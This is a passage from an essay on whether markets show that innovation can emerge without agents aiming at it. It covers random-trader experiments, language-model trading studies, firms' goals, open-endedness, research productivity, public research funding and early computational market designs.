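Now leave everything to chance. In one arrangement, a clerk pairs buyers with sellers by drawing lots. In the other, the six hold a random auction. Each buyer names a random price between zero and his limit, and each seller names one between her limit and 40. If the highest bid is at least as high as the lowest asking price, those two trade and leave. Then the rest name new prices, until no more trades are possible. The table gives the average total gain, first if people can't refuse a loss and then if they can. (In the auction where they can't, everyone names a price between 0 and 40.)

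| | People can't refuse a loss | People can refuse a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs drawn by lot | 15.0 (50%) | 23.3 (78%) |
| Random auction | 15.0 (50%) | 29.4 (98%) |

If nobody can refuse, all three bicycles change hands. The buyers value them at 75 in total and the sellers at 60, so the gain is 15 however they are paired. When a clerk draws the pairs, the right to refuse helps, but he may still match the buyer at 35 with the seller at 30. The auction makes that match unlikely, because a buyer who can go up to 35 tends to name higher prices than one who has to stop at 15. The buyer at 35 makes the first purchase 77% of the time. Although the prices are random, their limits carry information about who values a bicycle most.

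The auction's mistakes also tend to be small. Suppose a seller has an item that costs her nothing, one buyer values it at 100, and a large crowd of others value it at 50. Everyone makes one random bid up to their limit, and the highest bid wins. Someone in the crowd will almost certainly bid close to 50. The first buyer bids less than that half the time, and the item then goes to someone who values it 50 less, so the average loss is 25. If the crowd valued the item at 90, he would lose it 90% of the time, but each mistake would cost only 10, for an average loss of 9. If the crowd valued it at 10, he would lose it 10% of the time at a cost of 90, which also averages 9. The average loss is highest when the crowd values the item at 50, where it is 25% of what the item is worth to the first buyer.

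This agrees with Sunder's figure for a market where traders must honour their bids and the highest bid wins. Random traders in such a market achieve at least 75% of the possible gains on average. If sellers also name prices, the minimum rises to 81% when traders have many rounds to reach a deal, but falls to 50% when they have only one.

Sunder also describes experiments he ran with Karim Jamal on markets for assets of uncertain value. Some of their artificial traders weighed evidence correctly, while others used rules of thumb that psychologists know to be biased. Markets made up of either kind of trader reached the same prices. People can evidently reason badly and still trade well together, at least under favourable rules.

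### What the random traders still needed

The random traders did less well on prices than on gains. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that their average price can be far from the predicted one if supply and demand aren't roughly mirror images of each other. In the bicycle market they roughly are, so prices that are too high tend to cancel out those that are too low. But if there are more sellers than buyers and every seller has a limit of 20, competition should bring the price down to 20. Random sellers never ask for less than 20 and nearly always ask for more, so the average price has to be above 20.

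The buyers and sellers in this example would still achieve all the possible gains, because one seller is as good as another. The objection therefore barely weakens the result about gains. It matters more for Hayek's tin market, where users rely on the price to learn how scarce tin is. Cliff and Bruten built traders that learn in a simple way, and their markets came significantly closer to the human results.

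Smith had already tried the lopsided case with people. He gave every seller a card marked $3.10, and prices settled about 20 cents above that because sellers saw little point in selling at $3.10 for no gain. He then ran the same market again but paid the students their gains in cash, plus a few cents for each trade. This gave the sellers more reason to trade but no more information about the market, and by the third round every trade was at $3.10.

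Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject both of Gode and Sunder's main conclusions. They deny that the prices converged at all. In their simulations, the typical spread of prices within a round was about five times as large among random traders as among people. Traders who estimated from past offers how likely a price was to be accepted did about as well as people.

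Their other objection concerns the ban on losses. Gode and Sunder had treated it as a market rule, like a rule against spending money you don't have. A market's organisers can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but they can't stop her from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because they don't know how much she values it. To enforce such a rule, Gjerstad and Shachat write, they would have to question buyers, search them and confiscate their spare cash. So the traders themselves must be avoiding losses. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, likewise concludes that the random traders have more than zero intelligence, since they make only trades that leave them better off.

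The bicycle table supports this objection, since the random auction does no better than a clerk drawing lots when traders can't refuse a loss. But refusing a loss takes very little rationality, as Sunder emphasises, and in the table it achieves only 78% without the auction. Gode and Sunder were wrong to give the rules all the credit, though they were right that good rules require very little of the traders.

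The traders do need to know their own limits, which the card gives them in the laboratory. An AI service that sells its work would have to estimate its own costs to avoid a loss.

### Language models as traders

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, tested whether much cleverer programs do better than these simple ones. They used large language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots, and recreated Smith's first test, with the same 22 limits and a predicted price of $2.00. All the traders in a market ran on the same model, either GPT-5.4, its smaller version GPT-5.4 mini, or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

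On each turn, a computer picked a trader at random who could make an offer. The trader saw its own limit, the best current bid and asking price, and the history of all offers. The researchers told each trader to maximise its profit, but the rules didn't stop it from making a loss. Each experiment had five rounds of up to 300 turns, and the researchers ran every experiment ten times.

The table compares the averages with the results from Smith's single group of students. "Spread" is how far prices typically were from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. The students' share of the gains follows from Smith's record of who traded.

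| Traders | Trades in round 5 | Average price in round 5 | Spread in round 1 | Spread in round 5 | Share of possible gains in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8% | 3.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |

Only the GPT-5.4 mini markets improved steadily. The share of possible gains achieved in the GPT-5.4 markets fell to 36% in the fourth round, with about two trades when there should have been six.

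Struski and colleagues trace the missing trades to haggling. Most traders improved on the best offer by one cent, and GPT-5.4 traders mostly waited until the gap between the bid and the asking price had almost closed. Closing a $1.50 gap a cent at a time takes 150 turns, or half the round, and produces one trade. Gemini traders would accept an offer when the gap was still about 50 cents.

A capable trader might haggle even when she could profit by trading at once. Suppose a buyer who will pay at most $3.25 sees an asking price of $2.50. She can accept and gain 75 cents, or bid a cent more than the best bid and hope to gain more later. Haggling may well be better for her, but if all 22 traders do it, the round ends before most of them have traded. A random buyer with the same limit would bid at least $2.50 on 23% of her turns, so she would often take the deal by accident.

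That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 sometimes bargained poorly. After one side made the first offer, traders on the other side almost always opened at their own limits, which leaves them no gain if someone accepts. The students also faced a time limit, but they made their trades.

The experiment is weak evidence that more capable models trade worse in general. It compared only three models, and the researchers stress that they didn't design it to test the effect of size. Longer rounds might have allowed more trades, and newer models or different instructions might produce different results. The experiment does show that traders can be more than intelligent enough for a market and still do badly in it.

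Different rules may help such traders. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had language models form pairs, as employers and job applicants do. The models generally reached better and more stable matches when they submitted their preferences to a central procedure than when they negotiated freely.

This supports the first half of premise 2, but only for prices, since none of these traders could invent anything to sell. Someone with a new product has no card, doesn't know what anyone will pay for it, and usually has to spend money before she can find out. So she can't follow even the simple rule of never trading at a loss.

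Smith tried a small version of this problem in a pilot experiment. At the start of each round, sellers chose whether to produce, and those who did had to pay the cost on their cards even if they sold nothing. The market still moved towards the predicted price, but more slowly than in his other tests, since sellers who had already paid their costs were under pressure to accept low offers. One seller made a loss in the first round and stayed out for the rest of the experiment. These sellers had to decide whether producing was worth the risk, which the random traders in Gode and Sunder's market never had to do. But they still knew exactly what they would be making and that other people had come to buy it.

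### Firms have goals too

One objection to premise 2 is that firms themselves pursue goals. The firms in Aghion and Howitt's model want the next patent, the people in Witt's account want their old profits back, and Penrose thought that new firms appear because somebody expects to make money. If everyone who innovated in a market was pursuing a goal, markets are evidence only that many agents can innovate together, not that innovation can happen without agents.

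Defenders of the argument can reply that a participant's goal is different from a goal of the whole. Smith's first test is an unusually exact example. If everyone who would gain at a given price expects to trade at it, their expected gains total $11.50 at $3.00, $8.50 at $2.50, and $7.50 at $2.00, the lowest total at any price. An observer could therefore describe the market as trying to minimize this total. Smith calls this the market's "teleological goal", but none of the students had heard of it. Smith quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who wrote of a similar quantity that "no competitor in the market will be aware of or concerned with it".

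So a market can behave as if it had a goal that none of its participants has. That is enough to defend one part of premise 2, the claim that nobody aimed at the overall outcome. It doesn't support the claim that the participants' own goals were limited.

A narrow goal can be completed, whereas an open-ended goal leaves more to do after each success. An engineer who wants a lamp that survives rain can stop once she has one, but an owner who wants his profits to keep growing has to find something else to do once the lamp sells. Both have goals, so the objection that firms have goals refutes premise 2 only if innovation depends on open-ended goals like the owner's.

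Even the owner wants money rather than endless invention, and Baumol's examples show that he may make more of it by suing his competitors. Whether his ambition leads to new products depends on how else he could make a profit.

### Planning inside firms

Much of what people credit to markets happens inside organisations, where prices play a small part. In "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate everyone. He observed that a worker who moves from one department to another usually does so because a manager told him to, not because the price of his work changed.

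Coase answered that using a market costs something. Buyers have to find out prices, then negotiate a contract for each transaction. Suppose a lamp maker can hire a driver for 80 a day, but spends another 30 worth of her time each morning finding one and agreeing terms. An employee costs her 90 a day in wages and 10 in supervision, so she will prefer the employee, at 100 instead of 110. He agrees in advance to follow her instructions within certain limits, so they don't need a new contract for each trip. But a firm becomes harder to manage as it grows. Coase argued that it expands until organising one more transaction inside would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

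In "Organizations and Markets" (1991), Simon imagined a visitor from Mars looking at the Earth through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. He thought the visitor would see mostly green and would be surprised to hear people call this a market economy.

Much of the lithium-ion battery's development took place inside firms. Yoshino's carbon fibre came from another part of Asahi Kasei, and Sony's managers decided which research projects would continue. A firm is what Hayek called an economy, an organisation with one ranking of ends. Coase and Simon therefore strengthen the objection from firms' goals, since managers who expect to profit plan many of the trials that markets select among.

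But the same picture offers some support for premise 2. Most people in the green areas are employees. Simon pointed out that they don't own the firm, so under standard theory they have little reason to care about its profits beyond what pay and supervision can enforce. He thought authority, rewards and loyalty to the organisation explain why they work as well as they do. A chemist may spend years on new coatings because that is her job and she is proud of it, without wanting the company's profits to grow for ever. So a firm can pursue an open-ended goal even though most of its employees have limited ones.

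Somebody still has to give the chemist her next task. In principle this could be a manager who was himself given a target, and so on up to the people whose money is at stake. It is hard to judge from history how much of the innovation depends on those people, because every large economy has had people who wanted ever more profit.

### Three imagined economies

Imagining economies without such people may help show what they contribute. In each of the following, a hundred workshops make bicycle lamps, and nobody has the open-ended goal of making profits grow.

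In the first economy, firms vary at random, as Alchian assumed at the start of his argument. Each year every workshop makes one random change to its lamp, and any workshop that runs out of money closes. If 5% close each year and nobody opens new ones, only about 8% will be left after 50 years. To keep the economy going, we could add a rule that a successful workshop splits in two. A programmer can write that rule, but in a real economy somebody has to pay for the second workshop and bear the loss if it fails.

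Chance also picks the direction of search, and how well that works depends on the product. Suppose a lamp has 20 details with two options each, and a line of workshops starts with half of them right. If every correct choice makes the lamp sell a little better and only improvements survive, the line needs about 59 random changes on average to get the rest right. If the lamp works only when all 20 are right, selection can't favor partly correct designs. There are over a million combinations, so at a hundred tries a year, the average wait is more than 10,000 years. The lithium-ion battery was partly like the second kind of lamp, since neither the Oxford cathode nor Yoshino's anode could earn anything until someone deliberately combined them.

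In the second economy, as in Nelson and Winter's simulation, firms search only when results are poor. Each owner wants to earn 50,000 a year and looks for improvements when she earns less. She bears the loss if her idea fails. She also chooses where to look, usually starting with whatever is causing the trouble. If brass has become expensive, for example, she looks for another metal. A limited goal can even lead an owner to enter a new market. A clockmaker whose income has dropped to 30,000 may start making lamps to regain his old standard of living.

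As in the simulation, one owner's improvement can set off another's search. But if demand grows and all the owners earn 60,000, the searching can stop, because none of them has any reason to look for a better lamp. A satisfied owner may not expand either, and then she puts no pressure on the others. A single owner who always wanted more could keep the other 99 searching, so an economy might need very few people with open-ended goals to keep the search going.

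In the third economy, services act only when commissioned. A cycling club orders a lamp that lasts through a winter night. The lamp service finds that no existing battery is good enough, so it orders a better one from a battery service, which orders a new material. One request leads to three new products, and each service stops once it has delivered.

Here the customers decide what to start. The club picks the general direction, and the services fill in the details. If the club pays by the hour, it bears the loss when the lamp can't be made. If it pays only for a working lamp, the service bears that risk, and its owner has to decide whether the job is worth attempting. The owner also has to decide whether to set up a new service before anyone has placed an order for it.

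Customers' wants could keep this economy busy for a long time even if no single customer's wants were unlimited. Governments acted somewhat like such customers when they paid for early battery research to save oil, but the first big buyers of the batteries were camcorder makers. Somebody had to notice that use and risk money on it before any camcorder owner asked for it. Services that work only on commission would leave such opportunities to their customers or owners.

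### How far the objection goes

In all three economies, most of the work can go on without open-ended goals. The difficulty is in starting new ventures, because somebody has to put up money for one that may fail and choose it over others before there are any sales to judge by. The best case for the objection is that people who always want more do this reliably. They keep looking for opportunities that nobody has asked them to find, even when the economy is comfortable. If we remove them from a market, we can't assume that the rest will go on as before.

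Defenders have a good partial answer, which is that people can start something new without having an open-ended goal. A government may want to import less oil, a club may want a lamp, and a clockmaker may want his income back. As long as new people with new problems keep arriving, the market as a whole can keep innovating even if each of them would be content to stop. Ambition is also not enough, since many Romans wanted to be richer and Rome's economy did not keep innovating.

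I think the objection succeeds against premise 2 as a description of history, because real markets have contained many people with open-ended goals, and some of them paid for the trials. But the objection doesn't establish that such people are necessary. A more accurate premise would be that nobody aimed at endless innovation, though some participants did aim at endless profit. That premise doesn't imply that AI services with limited tasks could take over every role in the process. They could most easily replace the chemist, and perhaps her manager. The hardest person to replace is the one who decides, with money at risk, whether there should be a next project at all.

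## Whether innovation in markets is open-ended

Premise 1 of the argument from markets is that market economies have kept producing new goods and methods. Two centuries of growth support this premise, but the conclusion about AI services requires innovation to be open-ended. Growth alone doesn't show that, because an economy could also grow by making more of the same cloth every year.

### A test for open-endedness

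Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by how well someone can predict what comes next. An observer watches a system produce a series of things, such as inventions, and forecasts later ones from those she has seen. A scoring rule, fixed in advance, measures how wrong her forecasts are. The system is open-ended for her if its products are both novel and learnable. They are *novel* if, however far ahead she looks, something later will be even harder to predict. They are *learnable* if she can predict any product better after seeing more of what came before it.

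In symbols, let error(t, T) be the error she can expect when she has seen the first t products and forecasts product T:

novel: for every t and every later T, some still later T′ has error(t, T′) > error(t, T)

learnable: error(t′, T) < error(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

Random noise fails this test. If a television shows only static, the observer soon learns that every pattern of dots is equally likely, and from then on next year's static is no harder to predict than tomorrow's. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, the surprises continue, but the old channels don't help her predict the next one, so the series isn't learnable.

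A price that settles to equilibrium isn't open-ended either. In Smith's first experiment, the average price was close to the predicted price by the fifth round. An observer learns a lot from the early rounds but is surprised less often by later ones. If a mine floods, the price of tin can move again, but the flood is the source of that surprise.

Yearly improvement of a single product usually doesn't count as open-ended. If a lamp becomes exactly 5% brighter every year, an observer who has worked out the rate can predict its brightness in any later year. But whether improvement counts as open-ended depends on what the observer is trying to predict. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. An observer who forecasts only the number will find little that is new, but one who wants to know how engineers will achieve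 the next doubling may find a great deal. Hughes and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer, and treat the rule for scoring her predictions as a statement of what she finds interesting.

The formal definition is also easier to satisfy than it looks. Suppose a coin toss decides each year whether the lamp's brightness rises by 0 or by 20 units. A forecast made today will typically be off by 10 units for next year, 20 for four years ahead, and 100 for a hundred years ahead, so the brightness is always harder to predict further into the future. Each year that passes improves the forecasts for later years. The lamp therefore passes both parts of the test, although nobody would call it endless invention. The test is informative only if the observer is predicting something richer than a single number, such as how a product works.

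On that basis, the series of new industries since 1800 counts as open-ended, at least so far. SIEPR's *Which revolution is more historic*, an article from a Stanford research institute, includes the telephone (1876), the internal combustion engine (1877) and the aeroplane (1906) among its breakthroughs. An engineer in 1800 who knew about steam engines might have guessed at railways, but would have found the telephone harder to foresee and the computer harder still. Someone who had studied the telegraph would have had a better chance of foreseeing the telephone.

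Nobody can test that engineer, but *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) came fairly close by comparing the texts of patents. It counts a patent as important if it differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which roughly means that it was new and that other inventors could build on it. In the 1880s, most of the important patents concerned electricity or transport. Between the two world wars chemistry took over from transport, and since the 1980s computing and communications have led. The novelty has therefore moved from one field to another, but this is only indirect evidence that the industries pass the test, because similar wording isn't the same as predictability.

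A pass also covers only the period observed. Hughes and colleagues call a system *finitely* open-ended if it passes up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an AI agent that learned an ever wider range of tasks in a simulated world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because both the tasks and the agent's neural network were limited. Two centuries of new industries can't rule out a similar limit in markets.

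### Why the observer matters

Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find each design surprising but could learn nothing from it. An alien who already knew everything about flight would understand the designs but find none of them new. Only an observer in between, such as an engineering student, would find the system open-ended, because the designs would surprise the student and the student could learn from them.

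AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go partly by playing against itself, is a real example. Human experts can study its moves and improve, yet later versions still surprise and beat them. No version would be novel to a player who already knew the perfect strategy. An average player eventually can't follow what the program is doing.

For a market, the natural observer is society, since no one person can follow every industry. Hughes and colleagues think that human technology is open-ended for us only because we can compress knowledge into a form our collective memory can hold. A student today can learn in a term what took physicists a century to work out. If inventions came faster than anyone could write usable textbooks about them, firms might still sell new products, but the series of inventions would no longer be open-ended for human observers.

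### Ladders that may have a top

The history of innovation can't show that it will continue, and neither can Aghion and Howitt's model of growth, because the model assumes that a further improvement is always possible.

Suppose again that ten research teams together have a 10% chance each year of finding the next rung. The table shows average progress on three ladders if the teams never give up. On the second ladder, each rung takes 10% longer to find than the one before. On the third, each improvement is half the size of the last.

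| Ladder | Rungs after 100 years | Quality after 100 years | Rungs after 1,000 years | Quality after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rung adds 20% | 10 | 6.2 times | 100 | 83 million times |
| Every rung adds 20% but takes 10% longer to find | 7 | 3.6 times | 25 | 95 times |
| Rungs add 20%, 10%, 5% and so on | 10 | 1.46 times | 100 | 1.46 times |

The firms have the same goals and the same patents in all three cases. On the second ladder progress slows but never stops, and on the third it practically stops within a century. Real firms would stop research on the third ladder even sooner, once the next improvement was worth less than the research would cost.

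Paul Romer's 1990 growth model contains a similar assumption. A given number of researchers find new ideas in proportion to the number already known, so when the stock of ideas doubles, they find twice as many a year. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) quotes Romer's comment that this proportionality "is what makes unbounded growth possible". Whether real research works this way is an empirical question.

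### More combinations than anyone can try

One reason to expect further innovation is that people can combine old ideas into new ones. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) based a model of growth on this process, which he compared to an agricultural research station crossing existing plant varieties to breed better ones.

Suppose people know about batteries, lamps, motors and bicycles. These four things form six pairs. A battery and a lamp make a torch, and a motor and a bicycle make a moped, while a motor and a lamp may make nothing useful. Adding the torch and the moped gives six things and 15 pairs, nine of them new. In general, n ideas form n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 ideas form 499,500.

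Now suppose a laboratory can test 1,000 pairs a year and one pair in a hundred yields a new idea. If it starts with 100 ideas, it needs about five years to test all the pairs and finds about 50 new ideas. The resulting 150 ideas form 6,225 pairs that it hasn't tried. Testing those takes about six more years and brings the total to about 212 ideas, which leaves over 11,000 untried pairs, or 11 years' work.

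The laboratory will never run out of pairs, but it will never find more than about ten useful ideas a year. Ten new ideas amount to 10% annual growth when it has 100 ideas, but only 1% when it has 1,000. This illustrates Weitzman's main point that growth depends less on the number of potential ideas than on how many of them people can turn into something usable.

The argument shows that possible combinations are practically unlimited, but not that useful ones are. If the share of useful pairs falls fast enough as the list grows, the laboratory could run out of useful ideas with millions of pairs still untested.

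Jones (2021) returned to the idea in *Recipes and Economic Growth* and considered what happens when better combinations are much rarer. Suppose one recipe in ten scores at least 1 for quality, one in a hundred at least 2, one in a thousand at least 3, and so on. Each extra point then takes ten times as many attempts. But the number of recipes grows quickly with the number of ingredients, because a cook can include or leave out each one. Ten ingredients give about a thousand recipes, the best of which will score about 3. Twenty give about a million, the best of which will score about 6. Doubling the ingredients therefore doubles the quality of the best recipe. This works only if someone can find the best of a million recipes, so the limit that Weitzman identified still applies.

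### Are new ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested the assumption that a fixed number of researchers can keep growth steady. They defined research productivity as the rate of improvement divided by the amount of research behind it. They measured the amount of research as spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

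Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" Chip density grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. That is a fall of 6.8% a year, so the industry needed twice as many researchers about every ten years to keep the same pace. Other ways of counting the industry's research give falls by factors of 8 to 26.

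A 2017 working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues reports that yields of four American crops grew by about 1.5% a year on average from 1969 to 2009, while spending on research to improve seeds increased enormously. The last column also includes research on crop protection, such as pesticides.

| Crop | Rise in seed research | Change in productivity of seed research | Change when crop protection counts too |
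|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23 times | fell by a factor of 52 | fell by a factor of 12 |
| Soybeans | 23 times | fell by a factor of 19 | fell by a factor of 6 |
| Cotton | 11 times | fell by a factor of 4 | rose by a factor of 1.7 |
| Wheat | 6 times | fell by a factor of 12 | fell by a factor of 4 |

The size of the fall clearly depends on which research one counts, and for cotton there may have been no fall at all.

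New industries have not kept research productivity from falling. Bloom and colleagues found that across the whole American economy, research effort had risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. They looked at the whole economy because inventing new products might make up for the diminishing returns in each existing one, and new industries should show up in overall growth. Such an offset would fit the earlier result that single products usually fail the test for open-endedness while the run of new industries passes.

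Others dispute the choice of measure. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. Chips became roughly 3 million times as dense between 1971 and 2014, so a doubling in 2014 added about 3 million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971, and took 18 times as much research. Measured by transistors added, researchers became vastly more productive. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title.

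Another reply is that slow growth doesn't prove a shortage of ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of seed companies that keep breeding better varieties that farmers don't buy, perhaps because switching is risky. Yields would stagnate even though the research had succeeded.

Fort and colleagues tried to separate the two by counting patents instead of measuring growth. They linked patents to records of all American firms with employees, from 1977 to 2021, and found that patents per dollar of research had risen. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10% more on research obtained about 2.6% more patents, and by the 2010s it obtained about 4.8% more. A firm's productivity still tended to grow when its stock of patents did. But the growth that remained after they allowed for patents had declined.

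Firms may now patent ideas they would once have ignored. But Fort and colleagues found similar results for breakthrough patents, which they identified with the measure of Kelly and colleagues. According to Asterisk's discussion of an earlier version of their paper, firms now produce three times as many breakthroughs per research dollar as they did in 1977. As Fort and colleagues acknowledge, patents cover only some ideas. The ideas that matter most for growth could be ones that nobody patents.

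*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) also mentions the possibility that newer technologies are less disruptive even though research is as efficient as ever.

If Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy is on something like the second ladder, where progress slows unless research keeps expanding. Innovation could still be open-ended, since open-endedness doesn't require any particular speed. If Asterisk is right that markets have become worse at spreading good ideas, premise 1 of the argument from markets looks safer, but premise 3 looks weaker, because selection and imitation work less well than they used to. No one in the dispute has found a top rung, and it is hard to see what evidence would reveal one in advance.

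### How much of the novelty comes from markets

Market economies also contain universities, public laboratories and government agencies that buy research. Fleming, Greene and colleagues (2019), in *Government-funded research increasingly fuels innovation*, measured how much American inventors depend on federally funded research. They counted a patent as relying on such research if the government owned the patent, if the patent acknowledged government support, or if it cited another patent or a scientific paper that acknowledged such support.

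By this measure, 28.2% of the patents granted to American inventors in 2017 relied on federal research, slightly below a peak of 30.0% in 2011. The share first passed 10% in 1975 and 20% in 1997, according to ITIF (2020), an American think tank. These patents also seem to have mattered more. Among corporate patents from 2010, those that relied on federal research received an average of 6.33 citations from later patents within five years, compared with 4.42 for the rest. They were also more likely to introduce words that no earlier patent had used, which suggests greater novelty.

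A citation doesn't prove that the inventor needed the research. An inventor may cite a paper he read after making the invention, and a company might have paid for the same work if the government hadn't. Fleming and colleagues say they did not estimate what would have happened without federal money. In other ways their figure is too low, because it excludes research that influenced an inventor through a chain of several papers and work that only other governments funded.

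Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy and colleagues came closer to making the missing comparison in *What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (2025). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, ranks grant applications before deciding which to pay for. The researchers identified the grants that would probably not have been funded if the budget had been 40% smaller. More than half of the drugs they studied, all approved since 2000, had patents that cited research from such grants. Some would no doubt have appeared anyway, but the result suggests that even lower-ranked public research often contributes to commercial products.

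Most patents have no direct link to federal research, so a good deal of the novelty may well have come from markets themselves. Public science also resembles a market in that scientists know different things, try different approaches and copy what works, but no one selects their findings by profit and loss. The history that supports premise 1 therefore involves both markets and public science, and it can't show that markets alone would have kept innovating.

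### Why profit favours nearby improvements

Companies have good reasons to leave some research to others. Much of the benefit may go to competitors, and even a company that could keep all the benefit may have to wait too long for it.

Suppose a company can earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere. One project costs $10 million and will bring in $15 million in two years. Another costs the same but will bring in $100 million in 30 years. At 10% a year, the first return is worth $12.4 million today and the second only $5.7 million, so the company will choose the small, early improvement. A government that can borrow at 3% would value the distant return at $41 million and choose that project instead. The company also has to consider that patents normally last about 20 years. A patent on the Oxford cathode from around 1980 would have expired about a decade before electric cars became a mass product.

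Nearby projects also give clearer results. James March argued in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) that organisations tend to favour refining what they already do over trying new things, because refinements bring returns sooner and more reliably. A lamp maker who changes the shape of a lens can see next month whether sales have risen. If she pays for research into new materials, she may learn nothing for ten years, and if the project fails, she may still not know whether the idea or the team was at fault.

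But a series of nearby steps can lead a long way. Hughes and colleagues discuss Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's argument that the stepping stones to an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal, so people who aim straight for it can miss them. Few people trying to build an electric car in 1991 would have started with camcorders, yet camcorder makers helped create the market that made lithium-ion cells cheap enough for cars. Companies seeking early profits found a stepping stone that people with a more ambitious plan could easily have missed.

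Investors have also found ways to pay for less certain projects. A venture capital fund might put $10 million into each of ten young companies. If nine fail and the tenth returns $250 million, the fund has made a good profit, so it can back ideas that will probably fail. Fleming and colleagues found that 34.6% of patents held by venture-backed companies from 1976 to 2016 relied on federal research, compared with 21.7% of all corporate patents. They suggest that young companies can't afford much research of their own and look for promising technology to license. Venture capital therefore helps bring distant science to market, but often after the public has paid for the earliest stage. Most funds must return their investors' money within about ten years, so they can accept a high risk of failure more easily than a long delay.

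Large companies can sometimes wait longer. According to Fort and colleagues, firms with more than 10,000 workers obtained about 70% of American firms' breakthrough patents at both the start and end of the period studied, so big companies don't only make small refinements. A famous example is Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, whose scientists invented the transistor in 1947. AT&T wanted to replace the fragile vacuum tubes and slow mechanical switches in its network, but its first large electronic exchange didn't open until 1965. It could wait because it had a regulated monopoly on most American telephone service and could recover research costs from its customers, which fits Schumpeter's view that protection can encourage innovation. AT&T lost much of that protection when the government broke it up in 1984, and basic research at Bell Labs shrank over the following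 decades.

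## Artificial economies built to solve problems

Traders in a laboratory market don't make anything. When people make something together, it can be hard to tell whose work helped. Suppose ten people work on a lamp one after another, and a customer pays only for the finished lamp. If it sells, some of the ten improved it, but others may have wasted their time or made it worse. Computer scientists call the problem of deciding who deserves the reward *credit assignment*. Since the 1980s, some of them have tried to solve it by having small programs buy work from each other. The programs take the place of the people in premise 3.

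### Paying the one before

The American computer scientist John Holland called his solution the *bucket brigade*, after a line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, by Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, describes it as a population of simple rules. Each rule has a condition, an action and a sum of money. When the condition fits the current situation, the rule bids an amount that depends on how much money it has. The highest bidders act, and they pay their bids to the rules that acted just before them and so created the situation. If an action is useful, an outside judge gives money to the rules active at that moment. Bankrupt rules disappear, and new ones start with a little money.

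A rule that only sets up the conditions for other rules can therefore earn enough to survive, because the next rule pays it for doing so. Over many attempts, the reward passes back to the early steps.

Kwee and colleagues point out that money could appear from nothing in Holland's scheme, which can cause inflation. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, identify another defect. Many rules were active at once and usually shared the reward, so a rule could earn money just by being active at the right moment, even if its action did harm. In practice, Holland's systems seldom sustained chains of more than a few rules.

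### A market inside the computer

Three decades before his report on AI services, Drexler made a broader proposal with the computer scientist Mark Miller. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) suggested that programs should own and trade the resources they run on. The owner of a computer's memory and processor time would charge programs for using them. Those programs would pass the cost on to the programs they served, perhaps adding a royalty for their own authors, and the person at the end of the chain would pay for everything.

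One of their reasons was Hayek's. Thousands of programmers each know something about which tasks are urgent and which can wait, and no operating system can collect all of that knowledge. They also saw that computers already had a problem with shared property. Many computers gave every running process an equal turn. If four programs ran one process each, each got a quarter of the machine's time. But if one split itself into five processes, it got five-eighths and left the others an eighth each. A program that had to pay for its time would gain nothing by splitting.

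Miller and Drexler also wanted to change how people sell software. Suppose a simple new program relies on five sophisticated ones that cost $200 each. Anyone who buys it gets all five, so it has to cost about $1,000, even for a customer who will use it twice. If each of the five programs cost a few cents per use instead, that customer could afford it and their developers would still earn money. Miller and Drexler hoped programmers would then build on each other's work instead of redoing it.

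They did not expect everything to be for sale. Like Coase, they thought that small transactions would cost more to negotiate than they were worth, so small programs would combine into something like firms, forming "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

This proposal contains an early version of the argument from markets. Miller and Drexler argued that a society can be highly intelligent, meaning it can achieve many different goals, even though it typically has no goals as a whole. They expected a large computational market to be intelligent in the same way. But human customers supplied the goals in their market, and people wrote the programs.

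Miller and Drexler asked why nobody had built such a system, since an obvious idea that no one has carried out may be a bad one. They answered that the overhead of accounting outweighs its benefits in a small system, and that programmers had found other ways to manage larger ones. In addition, academics ran many of the big networks and already rewarded useful software with reputation.

### The Hayek machine

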